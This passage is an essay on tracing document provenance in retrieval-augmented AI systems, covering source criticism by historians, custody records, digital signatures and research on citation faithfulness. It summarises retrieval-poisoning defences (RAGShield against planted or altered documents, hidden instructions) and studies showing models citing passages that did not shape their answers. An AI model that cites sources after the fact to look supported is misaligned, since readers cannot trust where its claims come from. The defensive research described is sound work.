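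If custody is unbroken, a reader can be fairly confident that nobody swapped the letter, but not that the file is complete. According to *From Digital Diplomatics to Digital Records Forensics*, a trusted recordkeeper must also show that it has no reason to alter the records or let others do so. The reseller fails this test, but the regulator would normally pass unless the dispute concerned its own mistake in certifying the factory.

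### What historians ask about a witness

Historians also use documents with no official form and no custodian, such as letters, memoirs and newspapers. Langlois and Seignobos (1906), in *Introduction to the Study of History*, set out a procedure for judging them that students used for generations. The historian first establishes who wrote the document, when and where, and whether copyists have corrupted the text (external criticism), then works out what the author meant and whether to believe it (internal criticism). Ernst Bernheim's German handbook of 1889 made a similar division.

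Whether a historian believes a source depends on the author's good faith and accuracy. To judge good faith, the historian asks whether the author stood to gain from a false statement, held a post that required making one, favoured one side or wanted to please an audience. Judging accuracy means asking whether the author was in a position to observe the fact, how soon they wrote it down and, if they relied on someone else, who that was.

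Langlois and Seignobos apply these questions to each statement separately, because an author can be right about one thing and wrong about another. If the regulator's letter also mentions how many people work at the factory, it is weaker evidence for that number than for the expiry date, because the regulator may only be repeating the supplier's figure.

They also insist on counting several documents that repeat one observation as one observation. Historians can often detect the copying from shared mistakes. If two manuscripts have the same errors in the same places, one scribe probably copied the other or both copied a third. Likewise, if three resellers post scans of the letter with the same smudge and the same crooked stamp, the buyer has only one source. The absence of shared mistakes is weaker evidence that documents are independent, since a writer who paraphrases an account may remove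 its mistakes.

### How Valla exposed the Donation of Constantine

In the Donation of Constantine, the fourth-century emperor appears to thank Pope Sylvester for curing his leprosy by giving him authority over the other patriarchs and over Rome and the western empire. Somebody probably wrote it in the eighth century. Nicholas of Cusa had already noticed that it disagreed with other documents, as HistoryLab's *Discourse on the forgery of the alleged donation of constantine* mentions. In 1440 Lorenzo Valla, an Italian scholar of Latin, assembled a full case against it. The main clues in Valla's *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine*, which Christopher Coleman translated in 1922, are these:

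1. **Motive.** Valla argued that no emperor would give away half his empire, and that Constantine's sons and the Senate would have protested.
2. **Consequences.** Nobody recorded Sylvester taking possession or appointing governors. Historians described later emperors ruling the same lands, and no coins of a pope ruling the empire had turned up.
3. **Transmission.** The text was missing from the oldest copies of the church law collection that supposedly contained it, and from the life of Sylvester that it supposedly came from.
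4. **Vocabulary.** The document lists "satraps" among Constantine's officials, a Persian title that Roman governments did not use. It also describes a diadem as a gold crown, when in Constantine's time it was a cloth band.
5. **Anachronism.** It names Constantinople as a seat of a patriarch at a time when Constantine had not yet founded the city.
6. **Date.** It gives the year as one in which Constantine and Gallicanus were both consuls for the fourth time. There was no such year.

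The first clue is the weakest, because rulers sometimes do surprising things. The fifth is close to decisive, because no author could have known the name of a city that did not yet exist. A defender could blame a later copyist for any one of the wrong words, but that explanation is implausible for so many errors that all point to a later century.

Valla had a motive of his own, since he was secretary to King Alfonso of Aragon, who was in conflict with Pope Eugenius IV over territory in Italy. This motive was a good reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it, because anyone who knew Latin and Roman history could examine the same clues. Likewise, when a reseller's competitor alleges forgery, a RAG system should check the specific evidence offered.

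### What is left in a retrieved passage

Suppose a RAG system had split the Donation into several passages and indexed them. A search for the pope's rights over Rome might return only the passage that grants them. The date, which is at the end of the document, would probably be in another passage, and the mention of Constantinople might be in a third. Checking the transmission would require other manuscripts. A model that received only the grant might still detect odd Latin, but not if the system had indexed a modern translation.

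The regulator's letter would likewise lose its letterhead, seal and signature, and perhaps its date. A copy downloaded from the reseller also comes without the rest of the regulator's file. The genre may become unclear, so that a sentence from a draft, an advertisement or a training example reads like one from an official decision. The content survives best, but it is the part a forger can copy most easily.

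One remedy is to attach descriptive data to each passage before indexing it. Lin, Feng and colleagues tested this in *A Preliminary Study of RAG for Taiwanese Historical Archives* (2025), using 228,135 documents from Taiwan's former provincial council and 56 questions written by history students. With keyword search, the share of relevant passages among the top five results rose from 0.21 to 0.48. Titles, abstracts and subject terms helped more than dates and names.

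The labels also caused a new kind of error. In one answer, the model took the name of a council session from one document's title and attached it to the content of another. In a different answer, it reported councillors' demands as measures the government had carried out, a mistake that attention to genre should prevent. The study measured whether labels improve search and answers, not whether they help a model spot a doubtful document.

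### Historians' own RAG systems

Historians have started to build systems around their own methods. *HistoRAG* (Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann, 2026) uses 102,189 articles published in the German magazine *Der Spiegel* between 1950 and 1979. The system keeps each passage's title, date, issue number and web address. It also separates searching from interpretation, so that a historian accepts or rejects sources before a model analyses them.

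Their experiments show how much a search can distort the evidence before anyone judges it. When they searched with 1970s words for computers, none of the top 50 passages came from the 1950s, although that decade supplied about 24% of the collection. Journalists in the 1950s had called computers "electronic brains". The system therefore divides the period into windows and retrieves the same number of passages from each. The distortion is a selection effect like those Ketelaar and Cook attributed to archivists, except that a user of ordinary RAG cannot see it happening.

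Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann also had four models score 30 readers' letters for relevance. The models ranked the letters in nearly the same order, but one never gave less than 5 out of 10, even to letters it described as irrelevant, so a fixed cut-off would admit different sources depending on the model. Models then interpreted a selection of letters. The historians traced a quotation from these interpretations and found it accurate and in context. But the models consistently read "Rationalisierung" as automation or job losses, and missed what the word meant to 1950s readers who remembered the efficiency movement of the Weimar years. Checking the citation would not have caught this failure of internal criticism. The system has not yet been tested with practising historians.

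Bian, Puren and Cafiero (2026), in *TRACE*, built a system to search French parliamentary debates and two Paris newspapers from 1887. It splits a question into parts, searches for each and marks every passage as accepted, rejected or held for later, with a short reason for each acceptance. On 1,752 questions, it placed an average of 85.6% of the correct documents in its top ten, more than any of the six systems they compared it with. The recorded reasons show a historian why the system treated a document as relevant, but not whether the newspaper's reporter was in the chamber or had a political motive to misreport the debate.

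Both the Taiwanese and the French systems reward agreement in ways that Langlois and Seignobos would have questioned. Lin and colleagues instruct their model to prefer facts that several passages support, but they don't check whether one passage copied another. TRACE ranks a document higher when several parts of a question lead to it, which Bian and colleagues call convergent evidence. This convergence is evidence that the document is relevant, but it doesn't corroborate the document's claims, because the system has found the same source several times. A false newspaper report would rank higher if it bore on three parts of the question.

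A system could instead use a model to work out who observed what. *LaunderBench* (2026) tested part of this skill by giving models chains of sources and asking them to label each one, for example as first-hand testimony or hearsay. Of the twelve models in its main panel, four made no mistakes, while some others labelled relayed reports as first-hand. Small open models made the opposite mistake and labelled nearly everything hearsay. Some models can therefore do this task if the prompt contains the chain. An operator that uses a cheaper model to write answers could have a stronger one label the sources beforehand, while the whole document and neighbouring documents are still available.

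## Recording a document's path from publisher to prompt

By the time the regulator's letter reaches the model, people and programs have copied, converted and cut it several times. A custody record lists who or what held, copied or changed the document at each step. It resembles the chain of custody for evidence in court, except that programs handle most of the steps. Nobody can ask a program afterwards what it did, so the operator has to set up each one to log its steps as they happen.

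Such a record can be short. *Med-CRAFT* (2025), a system that turns medical videos into question sets, uses ten fields per entry: an identifier, the original source, the operation, its input, its output, the person or program responsible, the time, the model version, the settings and a link to earlier entries. A user can follow the links back from a finished question to the video segment that supports it. A RAG operator could use nearly the same fields.

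### What each step can lose or change

An operator rarely sees the first step, publication. The operator can record the letter's author, date and version, but should mark them as stated rather than confirmed, and note whether the regulator has its own copy.

Reposting can make it harder to tell where the letter came from. The reseller may have received the scan from the supplier or from another reseller. Its website may also give the file a new name and upload date, and software can mistake the upload date for the date of the letter. The record should keep both dates and name whoever reposted the file. If nobody knows where the scan came from, the entry should be "unknown", because a blank could also mean that nobody looked.

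The first step the operator can observe is crawling, in which a program downloads the page. An address may redirect to another, and a website may send different pages to different visitors, so the crawler should save the file and log its hash value, the time, the address requested and the address reached. The operator should also check any digital signature at this point, because the extracted text alone is not enough to verify a signature on the file.

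Text extraction can do the most damage. Character recognition can turn 2025 into 2027, and a "WITHDRAWN" stamp across the page may come out as a few stray letters or disappear. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) recommends recording where each item was in the original: a section and character range for prose, a row, column and heading for a table cell, and an image region for a figure. It also recommends separate version numbers for the source and the extraction. With a single version number, an auditor could not tell whether the regulator had corrected its letter or the operator had upgraded its character recognition and got a different date from the same scan.

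Many collections contain the same text several times, so software removes duplicates. *ProvenAI* removed 464,067 redundant copies, almost half of its passages, while preserving their provenance links. Without such links, a program might discard a regulator's own page, keep a reseller's copy and leave no record of the better source. Merging near-duplicates is riskier, because a doctored letter may differ from the genuine one by a single digit, and merging the two could delete the evidence of fraud. The software should therefore compare dates and numbers before merging documents.

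When software cuts the text into passages, it should record where each passage starts and ends. A reader can then find the surrounding text, and an auditor can see when two passages seem to agree only because they overlap and contain the same sentence.

For indexing and ranking, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the retrieved passages, their documents, their similarity scores and the filter that determined which documents the user could see as items to record. The record should also include the embedding model's version, because scores from different models are not comparable. The date the software last checked the page would also help the buyer, since an index can keep returning a letter after the regulator has withdrawn it. A list of the passages that ranked just too low to reach the model would help too. It could show, for example, that the system had a withdrawal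 notice but didn't use it because the notice ranked eleventh and the model received only ten passages.

The last entry, for the prompt, records the exact text of each passage, its position and label, the prompt template and the model's configuration. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the EU AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems already presuppose such a record.

For the regulator's letter, a record with invented values might look like this:

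| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Publication | Stated author: the regulator. Stated date: March 12, 2024. Regulator's own copy: not found. Confirmation from the regulator: not requested |
| Reposting | Posted by: the reseller. Upload date: unknown. Origin of the scan: unknown |
| Crawling | Address requested and reached: the reseller's certificates page. Time: December 4, 2026, 09:14 UTC. Tool: crawler 3.1. File hash value: 7c1e… Saved copy: yes. Digital signature: none |
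| Text extraction | Tool: character recognition 5.2. Input: file 7c1e… Output: text b09a… Last digit of the expiry year: 7 (second choice: 1) |
| De-duplication | Same text at two other resellers' addresses, both kept. Near-duplicates with other dates: none |
| Cutting | Passage 1 of 1, characters 1 to 1,842 of text b09a… |
| Indexing | Embedding model: version 4. Page last checked: December 4, 2026 |
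| Ranking | Time of question: December 5, 2026, 14:02 UTC. Rank: 1 of 10. Score: 0.83. Filter: public documents |
| Prompting | Whole passage, in first place. Label: "scan displayed on the reseller's website on December 4, 2026". Template: version 12 |

The record is detailed from the crawl onwards and nearly empty before it, which is when a forger would have changed the date.

### A common vocabulary for custody records

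Organisations can exchange such records more easily if they describe them in the same way. The PROV standard from W3C uses three basic concepts. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as the scan. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent, which can be a person, an organisation or a program, bears some responsibility for what happened. In PROV's notation, the text extraction step could look like this:

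```
entity(ex:scan)
entity(ex:text)
activity(ex:recognition)
agent(ex:program)
used(ex:recognition, ex:scan, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:text, ex:recognition, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:recognition, ex:program, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:text, ex:scan)
```

The hyphens stand for optional details, such as the time. The last line is necessary because an activity can use something without the result deriving from it. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting activity used that paint, but the finished picture does not derive from it. Similarly, an answer may not derive from every passage in the prompt. The custody record can establish that the model received the letter, but PROV does not specify how to determine whether the date in the answer came from the letter.

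PROV statements are also only assertions, and anyone can write one that names the regulator as the author. The standard therefore allows "bundles", which are sets of provenance statements whose own provenance is recorded. The reseller's statement that the letter came from the regulator belongs in a bundle attributed to the reseller, separate from what the operator's crawler logged. If software merged the two, the reseller's claim would look like something the operator had found.

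### Pages that change or disappear

A changed page is harder to notice than a dead link, because the link still works even though the page no longer contains what the system retrieved. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) handles this by treating a web page and each of its versions as separate entities. If someone quotes a page before its author corrects it, the record can show that the quotation came from the earlier version, without implying a misquotation. A citation in a RAG answer should likewise identify the version by time and hash value, as well as giving the address.

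The reader then needs a way to see that version. Web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine save dated copies of pages, usually in a file format that stores the server's response with the page's address and the time of capture. An operator can save its own copies in the same format, but a copy at an independent archive is better evidence because the operator could not have edited it. Older copies can also reveal tampering. If an archive had captured the reseller's page a year earlier with the date 30 June 2025 in the letter, the buyer would have strong grounds for suspicion. An archived copy still doesn't show who wrote the letter.

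### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature could fill part of the gap in the record before the crawl. The regulator's software would compute the letter's hash value and combine it with a private key, a secret number that only the regulator holds. Anyone could check the resulting signature with the matching public key, and a certificate from a recognised authority would link that key to the regulator's name.

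A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this content. The content may still be false, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out about signed source information, and the signer may not be the author. The reseller could put its own valid signature on a forged letter, and a system that displayed "signature valid" next to the regulator's letterhead would make the forgery more convincing. Software should compare the signer with the stated author and report any mismatch.

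Thieves can also steal keys, so authorities publish which certificates they have revoked, and a checker has to see whether the signer's is among them. A signature alone doesn't establish when the letter was signed. The signer also needs a time stamp, for which an independent service signs the hash value together with the current time. This shows that the letter existed by then, but not that the certificate is still in force.

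### Signed source information for text

The best-known scheme for signing source information comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The scheme attaches a signed statement, called a manifest, that can describe who or what made a file and how the file has changed since. It is most familiar from photographs and video, but C2PA (2026) announced in February that version 2.3 of its standard also covered plain text documents.

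Plain text has no obvious place for a manifest, so C2PA's method encodes it as a run of invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background paper for the committee that maintains the Unicode character standard, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the method violates Unicode's rules for those characters, although they consider it unlikely to disrupt searching or display. C2PA treats the method as a last resort, according to Docs.rs' *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for a program that implements it. C2PA provides other methods for web pages and source code, and also allows publishers to store manifests separately from the text.

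Invisible characters are a poor way to carry a document's provenance manifest through RAG. Careful operators strip hidden text because attackers use it to smuggle in instructions, and this could delete the manifest, so software would have to read and check it first. Splitting a report into passages causes a similar problem, because a signature over the whole report can't verify a separate passage. The operator has to check the whole report, then rely on its own custody record to link the passage to it.

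The standard also has security problems. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined versions 2.2 to 2.4 and concluded that they do not achieve their stated security goals. The standard does not require checking programs to look for revoked certificates. Nikon revoked a camera's certificate in November 2025 after somebody used the camera to sign an AI-generated image, but one of Adobe's tools still reported the signature as valid, while another company's tool reported it as invalid. The researchers could also replace a file's time stamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

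C2PA said that version 2.3 strengthened validation and tamper detection. Golaszewski and colleagues acknowledge that it adopted some of their suggestions, but found that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Operators can still use it as one clue if they check for revoked certificates themselves and record the name and version of the program that accepted the signature.

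### Signatures that must last for decades

A signature on a safety certificate may need to hold for decades, far longer than the seconds needed to protect a web connection. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithms, but it rules out an immediate threat to the public and any effect on NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the problem. He advised people to assume that it affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, the two families of methods behind most of today's digital signatures.

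Someone able to forge signatures made with an old method could produce a letter today that appeared to carry the regulator's signature from 2024. To guard against this, an archive renews its time stamps. Before a method becomes unsafe, the archive obtains a new time stamp, made with a stronger method, that covers the document, its signature and the old time stamp. The new stamp shows that all three existed while forging them was still infeasible. A stamp added later wouldn't show whether the signature was made before or after forgery became possible. The archive repeats the renewal whenever a method ages, and if the hash function is weakening, it must also compute new hash values from the documents.

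Operators will need to change cryptographic methods more than once. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no system in use was affected. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, accordingly treats the ability to change algorithms as the real measure of readiness. A custody record should therefore name the method used for each signature and hash value, so that operators can find the entries that need renewal.

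### Most documents have no signature

Hardly anyone signs what they publish on the web, so a system that distrusted every unsigned page would reject most of it. When signatures are this rare, a missing one is almost no evidence of forgery. For example, if 1% of genuine letters are signed and no forgeries are, then 99% of genuine letters and 100% of forged ones are unsigned.

The objection holds for the web in general, but the figures can be very different for a particular publisher. Suppose the regulator signs every letter it issues as a file, and only 2% of those files lose their signature on the way to readers. A missing signature is then fifty times as common among forged files as among genuine ones. The system therefore needs to know each publisher's practice, and the custody record is a sensible place to note it. Scans remain an exception, since scanning a printout always removes the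 signature. In the buyer's case, it would help to ask the reseller for the original file. A reseller that has it can send it in a minute, so an unexplained refusal would be stronger grounds for doubt than the missing signature.

The objection also doesn't apply to the operator's own part of the path, because an operator can log crawling, extraction and every later step for any document, signed or not. A gap in that log is a fault in the system, but it isn't evidence that the letter is forged.

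### RAGShield: filtering documents by provenance

Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, uses provenance to protect government RAG systems against planted documents. When a document arrives, the system strips hidden text, computes a hash value and checks for a signature from a known source. Each source has a trust value τ, from 1.0 for statutes and the Federal Register to 0.1 for unsigned documents. The search then ranks passages by

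score = similarity × τ^α,

where α sets how much trust matters. With α = 1, an unsigned letter with a similarity of 0.85 scores 0.085, while an agency publication with τ = 0.8 and a similarity of 0.60 scores 0.48. The trust values follow the official rank of government documents, not measured error rates. Patil also designed intermediate levels for unsigned documents, such as those whose web address the system has verified or whose content matches several official sources, but had not built them in the first version.

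That version of the paper tests the design on 500 Wikipedia passages, 63 planted documents and 200 questions. Attacks succeeded 8–13% of the time without a defence and never with the full system. The provenance check by itself stopped outsiders but did not help against insiders with valid signing keys, who succeeded 8% of the time, or 11% when they adapted to the defence. A separate check, which compares new documents with the existing collection, stopped every attack in these tests even without the provenance check, so the experiment gives little evidence that signatures added protection. It also simulated both the signatures and the competing defences.

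Patil also offers a bound for attackers who can't forge signatures. If a fraction p of the documents has valid signatures, the attack success rate should be at most (1 − p) times the rate without the defence. The bound is convincing when p = 1, because such an attacker then can't add anything, but it doesn't follow for smaller values. Patil's introduction mentions an attack in which five planted texts among millions of documents succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker could still plant five texts if only 1% of a large collection were open to unsigned documents.

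In the first version, the system's main weakness is that it examines documents only when they arrive, which leaves it open to an insider who replaces a document already in the collection. These attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time. Patil proposes storing each document's hash and raising an alarm if it changes. Genuine corrections would also set off the alarm, so someone other than the editor would have to approve each change. The insider must also be unable to update the stored hash, which requires a log in which any later alteration is detectable.

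A later version of the paper uses real signatures and focuses on altered numbers. It also casts doubt on a result in the first version, which reported that the comparison check caught a change from $15,000 to $15,500. The embeddings of two such passages have a similarity of 0.9997, so a check that relies on embeddings would take no action. The new design extracts each amount and compares it with the corresponding amount elsewhere. In 2,742 passages from five US tax publications, it detected all 430 altered amounts, while a check based on embeddings alone missed 81.6% of them. In a separate test where attackers knew how the extraction worked, detection fell to 69.1%.

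All 430 alterations involved amounts that appeared in at least two passages, sometimes in different sections of the same publication. But the expiry date of one supplier's certificate may appear only in the letter and in the regulator's register. If the register is not in the collection, the new design has nothing to compare the letter with. If the collection includes three resellers' copies, the design might even count them as agreement and reject the regulator's correct date when it arrives. Patil counts separate publication channels as independent sources even when they all repeat one original decision, a looser standard than historians require.

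### Following a claim through its citations

A custody record follows one document, but a claim in that document may have passed through several others first. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes tools that would trace a claim back through all of them. Software would break documents into single claims, follow the citations for each and infer the likely source where an author cites nothing. It would then score every link in the chain, accounting for conflicts of interest and for sources that cite one another in a circle. A public database would store the results so that readers don't each have to repeat the same search.

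A tree of citations would help most when several documents copy a claim from the same source. If a trade magazine, a news site and a supplier's brochure all took the expiry date of 30 June 2027 from the letter, a search would show four sources, but the tree would show one. It would also show where each claim came from, which is the regulator for the expiry date but perhaps the supplier for the number of workers.

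Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier but warns that a model's errors accumulate over repeated steps. If software identifies each link correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five links in a chain right only about 77% of the time. Cost also limits how much the system can cover, and the system is hard to start because it makes most sense at a large scale. Forethought suggests beginning with parts that are useful alone, such as a reindexed Wikipedia, or with collections for RAG systems in fields where mistakes have serious consequences.

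Forethought also expects tracing through AI answers to be easy when the system uses RAG. That is true of the retrieved passages, which a good custody record lists exactly. But someone else can use an AI answer as a source, and if the model took the date from memory, the tree would attach it to an unrelated letter. Forethought would give little trust to AI answers without sources, to encourage developers to make them traceable. The same rule could reward a system for adding plausible citations after writing the answer, unless someone tests whether the cited passages affected it.

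## Testing whether a claim came from the document it cites

A custody record can show that the regulator's letter was in the prompt when the model produced the answer "30 June 2027", but not that the date came from the letter. If the letter is genuine and gives the right date, the buyer can still rely on the date, whether it came from the letter or from the model's training.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. To be faithful, the citation must also point to a document that influenced the statement. A common failure is post-rationalisation, in which the model answers from memory and then finds a passage that seems to match. In their example, a model has two documents, one naming Berlin as Germany's capital and one praising Berlin's nightlife, and it answers that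 the capital is Berlin. If the model already knew the answer and cited the first document because it matched that answer, the citation is correct but unfaithful. A reader can't tell this from the answer, because a faithful citation would look identical.

The objection holds for a buyer who opens the letter, confirms that it is genuine and finds the date in it, because that buyer has good evidence however the model arrived at its answer. A buyer who sees only the citation has weaker evidence, because the model may have picked the passage to match its answer. Suppose the model learned a wrong date in training, and each of ten passages has a 10% chance of repeating that date, perhaps because it comes from an outdated page. If the passages are independent, at least one will repeat the wrong date about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A model that picks passages to match its answer will then usually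 have one to cite, even when most of the passages disagree with it.

The citation also suggests that the model read the letter. The letter might state that the certificate lapses early if the factory fails an inspection, and a model that only looked for a matching date could miss this. Answering from memory also creates a practical problem for the operator, because the model will keep giving the old date if the regulator replaces the letter.

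### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation by adding irrelevant text to passages, which should not change the passage a model cites for the same answer. They gave Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG, real users' questions with passages from Wikipedia. After the model answered, they copied a short phrase from the answer into a passage that offered no evidence for it, and asked again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document, 57% when it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

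Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test but also measured how often a model cites the passage with nothing planted in it. For passages that the answer already cites for another sentence, this rate is 100% if a citation anywhere in the answer counts. After the planting, their baseline model cited such passages in 79–90% of cases, which would look like widespread post-rationalisation to anyone who didn't know about the 100% rate. The original test lacked this control, so its 55% is hard to interpret.

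The control rate is zero for passages that the model had not cited, so the count is meaningful. Khan and Bhuyan tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open Alibaba model with about 7 billion parameters. Its citation moved to the planted passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims in three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in one based on other web pages. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

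Khan and Bhuyan describe this as about one in seven citations being unfaithful, but the test doesn't establish that, because the model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article both times. The test shows that a model can cite a passage because its words match the answer, even when the answer came from another passage. That is a good reason to distrust citations as evidence of where an answer came from, but the test doesn't measure how many answers came from memory.

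They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. The agents' citations moved about as often as the original model's, in a study large enough to detect a change of roughly seven percentage points. This is unsurprising, since that training doesn't reward citing the right passage.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) suggests why a few words can be enough to prompt a citation. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the same question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones made the model more likely to begin a citation. When the document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question asked for Uganda's capital, much depended on the match between "Uganda" in the document and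 "Uganda" in the question. Replacing the values at the question's "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation. The values at the point where the model wrote the answer had less effect than the researchers had expected. Amplifying the components involved in citing by 20% produced more than 90% of the missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were right.

They conclude that a model can decide whether to cite through a process that runs in parallel with answering. If so, the model might cite a letter that names the right supplier and certificate, whatever date the letter gives. The evidence is limited because they studied only one model, mostly with one document at a time. They also did not map the components that produce the answer, so the two processes may overlap more than this account suggests.

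### Changing the value and asking again

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested where the answer came from, using a method they call counterfactual value substitution. It has four steps:

1. Find a value, such as a year, that occurs in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, but not in the question.
2. Replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
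3. Ask the same question again with the edited passages.
4. If the model now gives the false value, classify the claim as coming from the passages. If it repeats the original value, classify the claim as coming from memory.

In the buyer's case, a tester could change 2027 to 2030 in every retrieved copy of the letter. An answer of "30 June 2030" would show that the date came from the passages, while "30 June 2027" would suggest that it came from the model's training data or was a guess.

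They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model, with 800 questions per condition. The questions came from ASQA, a collection of factual questions with long answers, and each came with five passages. Between 19% and 24% of cases gave no usable result because the answer contained neither value. The rest gave these rates:

| Model | Claims from memory | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% |
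| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% |

Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, although the differences among the three largest could be due to chance. Model family mattered at least as much as size, since the Llama model relied on memory nearly twice as often as the Qwen model closest to it in size. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89–100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages, so a reader can infer almost nothing about where a claim came from by seeing that it has a citation.

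These are mostly facts from Wikipedia, which models are likely to have seen in training. The expiry date of one supplier's certificate is much more obscure, so a model is less likely to have memorized it. Abbas and colleagues checked which values Qwen2.5-7B could produce without any passages. By their test, 13.2% of the claims with those values came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the other claims.

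The rates also depend on how far the tester moves the value. The standard test moved dates by 18 to 40 years. When dates moved by 2 to 5 years instead, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for the 7B Qwen model and from 13.3% to 8.5% for the 14B model. When they moved by 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% for the 7B model and 17.6% for the 14B model. The prompt also affected the 7B model's rate, which was 5.4% with no worked examples and 12.6% with four.

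The effect of distance makes the results harder to interpret, because rejecting an impossible date is reasonable, and the model might have relied on the unedited passage. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that "resistance to contradicting evidence" describes what they measured better than "provenance" does. I would take the rates for the smallest changes as the best estimates, because a model has little reason to reject a date that is three years off unless it remembers the right one.

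The largest Qwen model often gave the planted value but questioned the source, which the test had not anticipated. For one question, the researchers edited the passages so that the last season of the television show *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029. The model's answer gave that year, cited two passages and added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. Its answers raised such doubts in 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, compared with six cases for the other five models combined. Abbas and colleagues count these claims as coming from the passages because the answers give the planted value. Without them, the model's rate would be 20.0% instead of 13.3%. For the buyer, this may be the best response, since it reports what the letter states and gives a specific reason to doubt it.

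### How reliable are the labels?

Three graduate students who had not co-written the paper each judged 120 answers from the largest Qwen model without seeing the automatic labels. At least two of them agreed on 116 answers, and their majority view matched the label on 96 of those. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the students attributed the claim to the model's memory while the test attributed it to the passages, usually because the model had followed the passage while objecting to it. If the students were right, the published rate of claims from memory is too low for this model.

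An earlier round of human checks had found a more serious mistake. The researchers had replaced the value in the body of each passage but not in its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text. If a model answered "2016", the test would count the claim as coming from memory, even though the model could have read it in the title. After the researchers corrected this, the rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 12.4% to 6.5% for the 1.5B model and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

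If someone repeats the test on a working RAG system, the expiry year might also be in a file name, a web address or the metadata that the system adds to each passage. An exact record of the prompt makes these copies easy to find, but a search for "2027" would miss a date written as "30/06/27".

### Removing passages

A tester can also delete part of the prompt and see whether the answer changes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this at random many times. Their program splits the retrieved text into sentences, deletes a random selection, and records the probability p that the model would still write the same statement. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

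log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was in the prompt and 0 otherwise, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's influence score. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This keeps the number of trials low, and in one example 32 were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

With 32 trials, ContextCite found influential sentences at least as well as the alternatives Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested, on two small models and three sets of tasks. It is particularly useful for finding why an answer is wrong. If the model mistook the renewal application deadline for the expiry date, a search for supporting text would find nothing, but ContextCite could still point to the sentence the model misread. In tests with malicious instructions hidden in the retrieved text, it ranked the instruction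 as the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

Deletion is less informative when the evidence is redundant. If the prompt contains three copies of the regulator's letter, deleting one leaves two that give the same date. ContextCite's random deletions would remove the date from all three in about one trial in eight, but the model might then supply it from memory. That would show that the model can give the date without the letter, but not whether it used the letter when it was present. Substitution avoids this problem because the substituted date differs from the remembered one, so the answer shows which the model used.

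*ProvenAI* tests influence by deleting one whole passage at a time. Its main evaluation covers 7,405 questions, of which the system answered 53.53% correctly, and it scored 71.55% for citations. But the citation score only compares the titles of the cited documents with those the benchmark lists as relevant. The evaluation ran without deletions because testing ten passages would have required about eleven runs per question, so the evidence about influence comes from a single example.

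In that example, the question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited the two right articles. *ProvenAI* then deleted each of the ten passages in turn, and classified one cited article as influential and the other as weak. It also classified seven uncited passages as influential.

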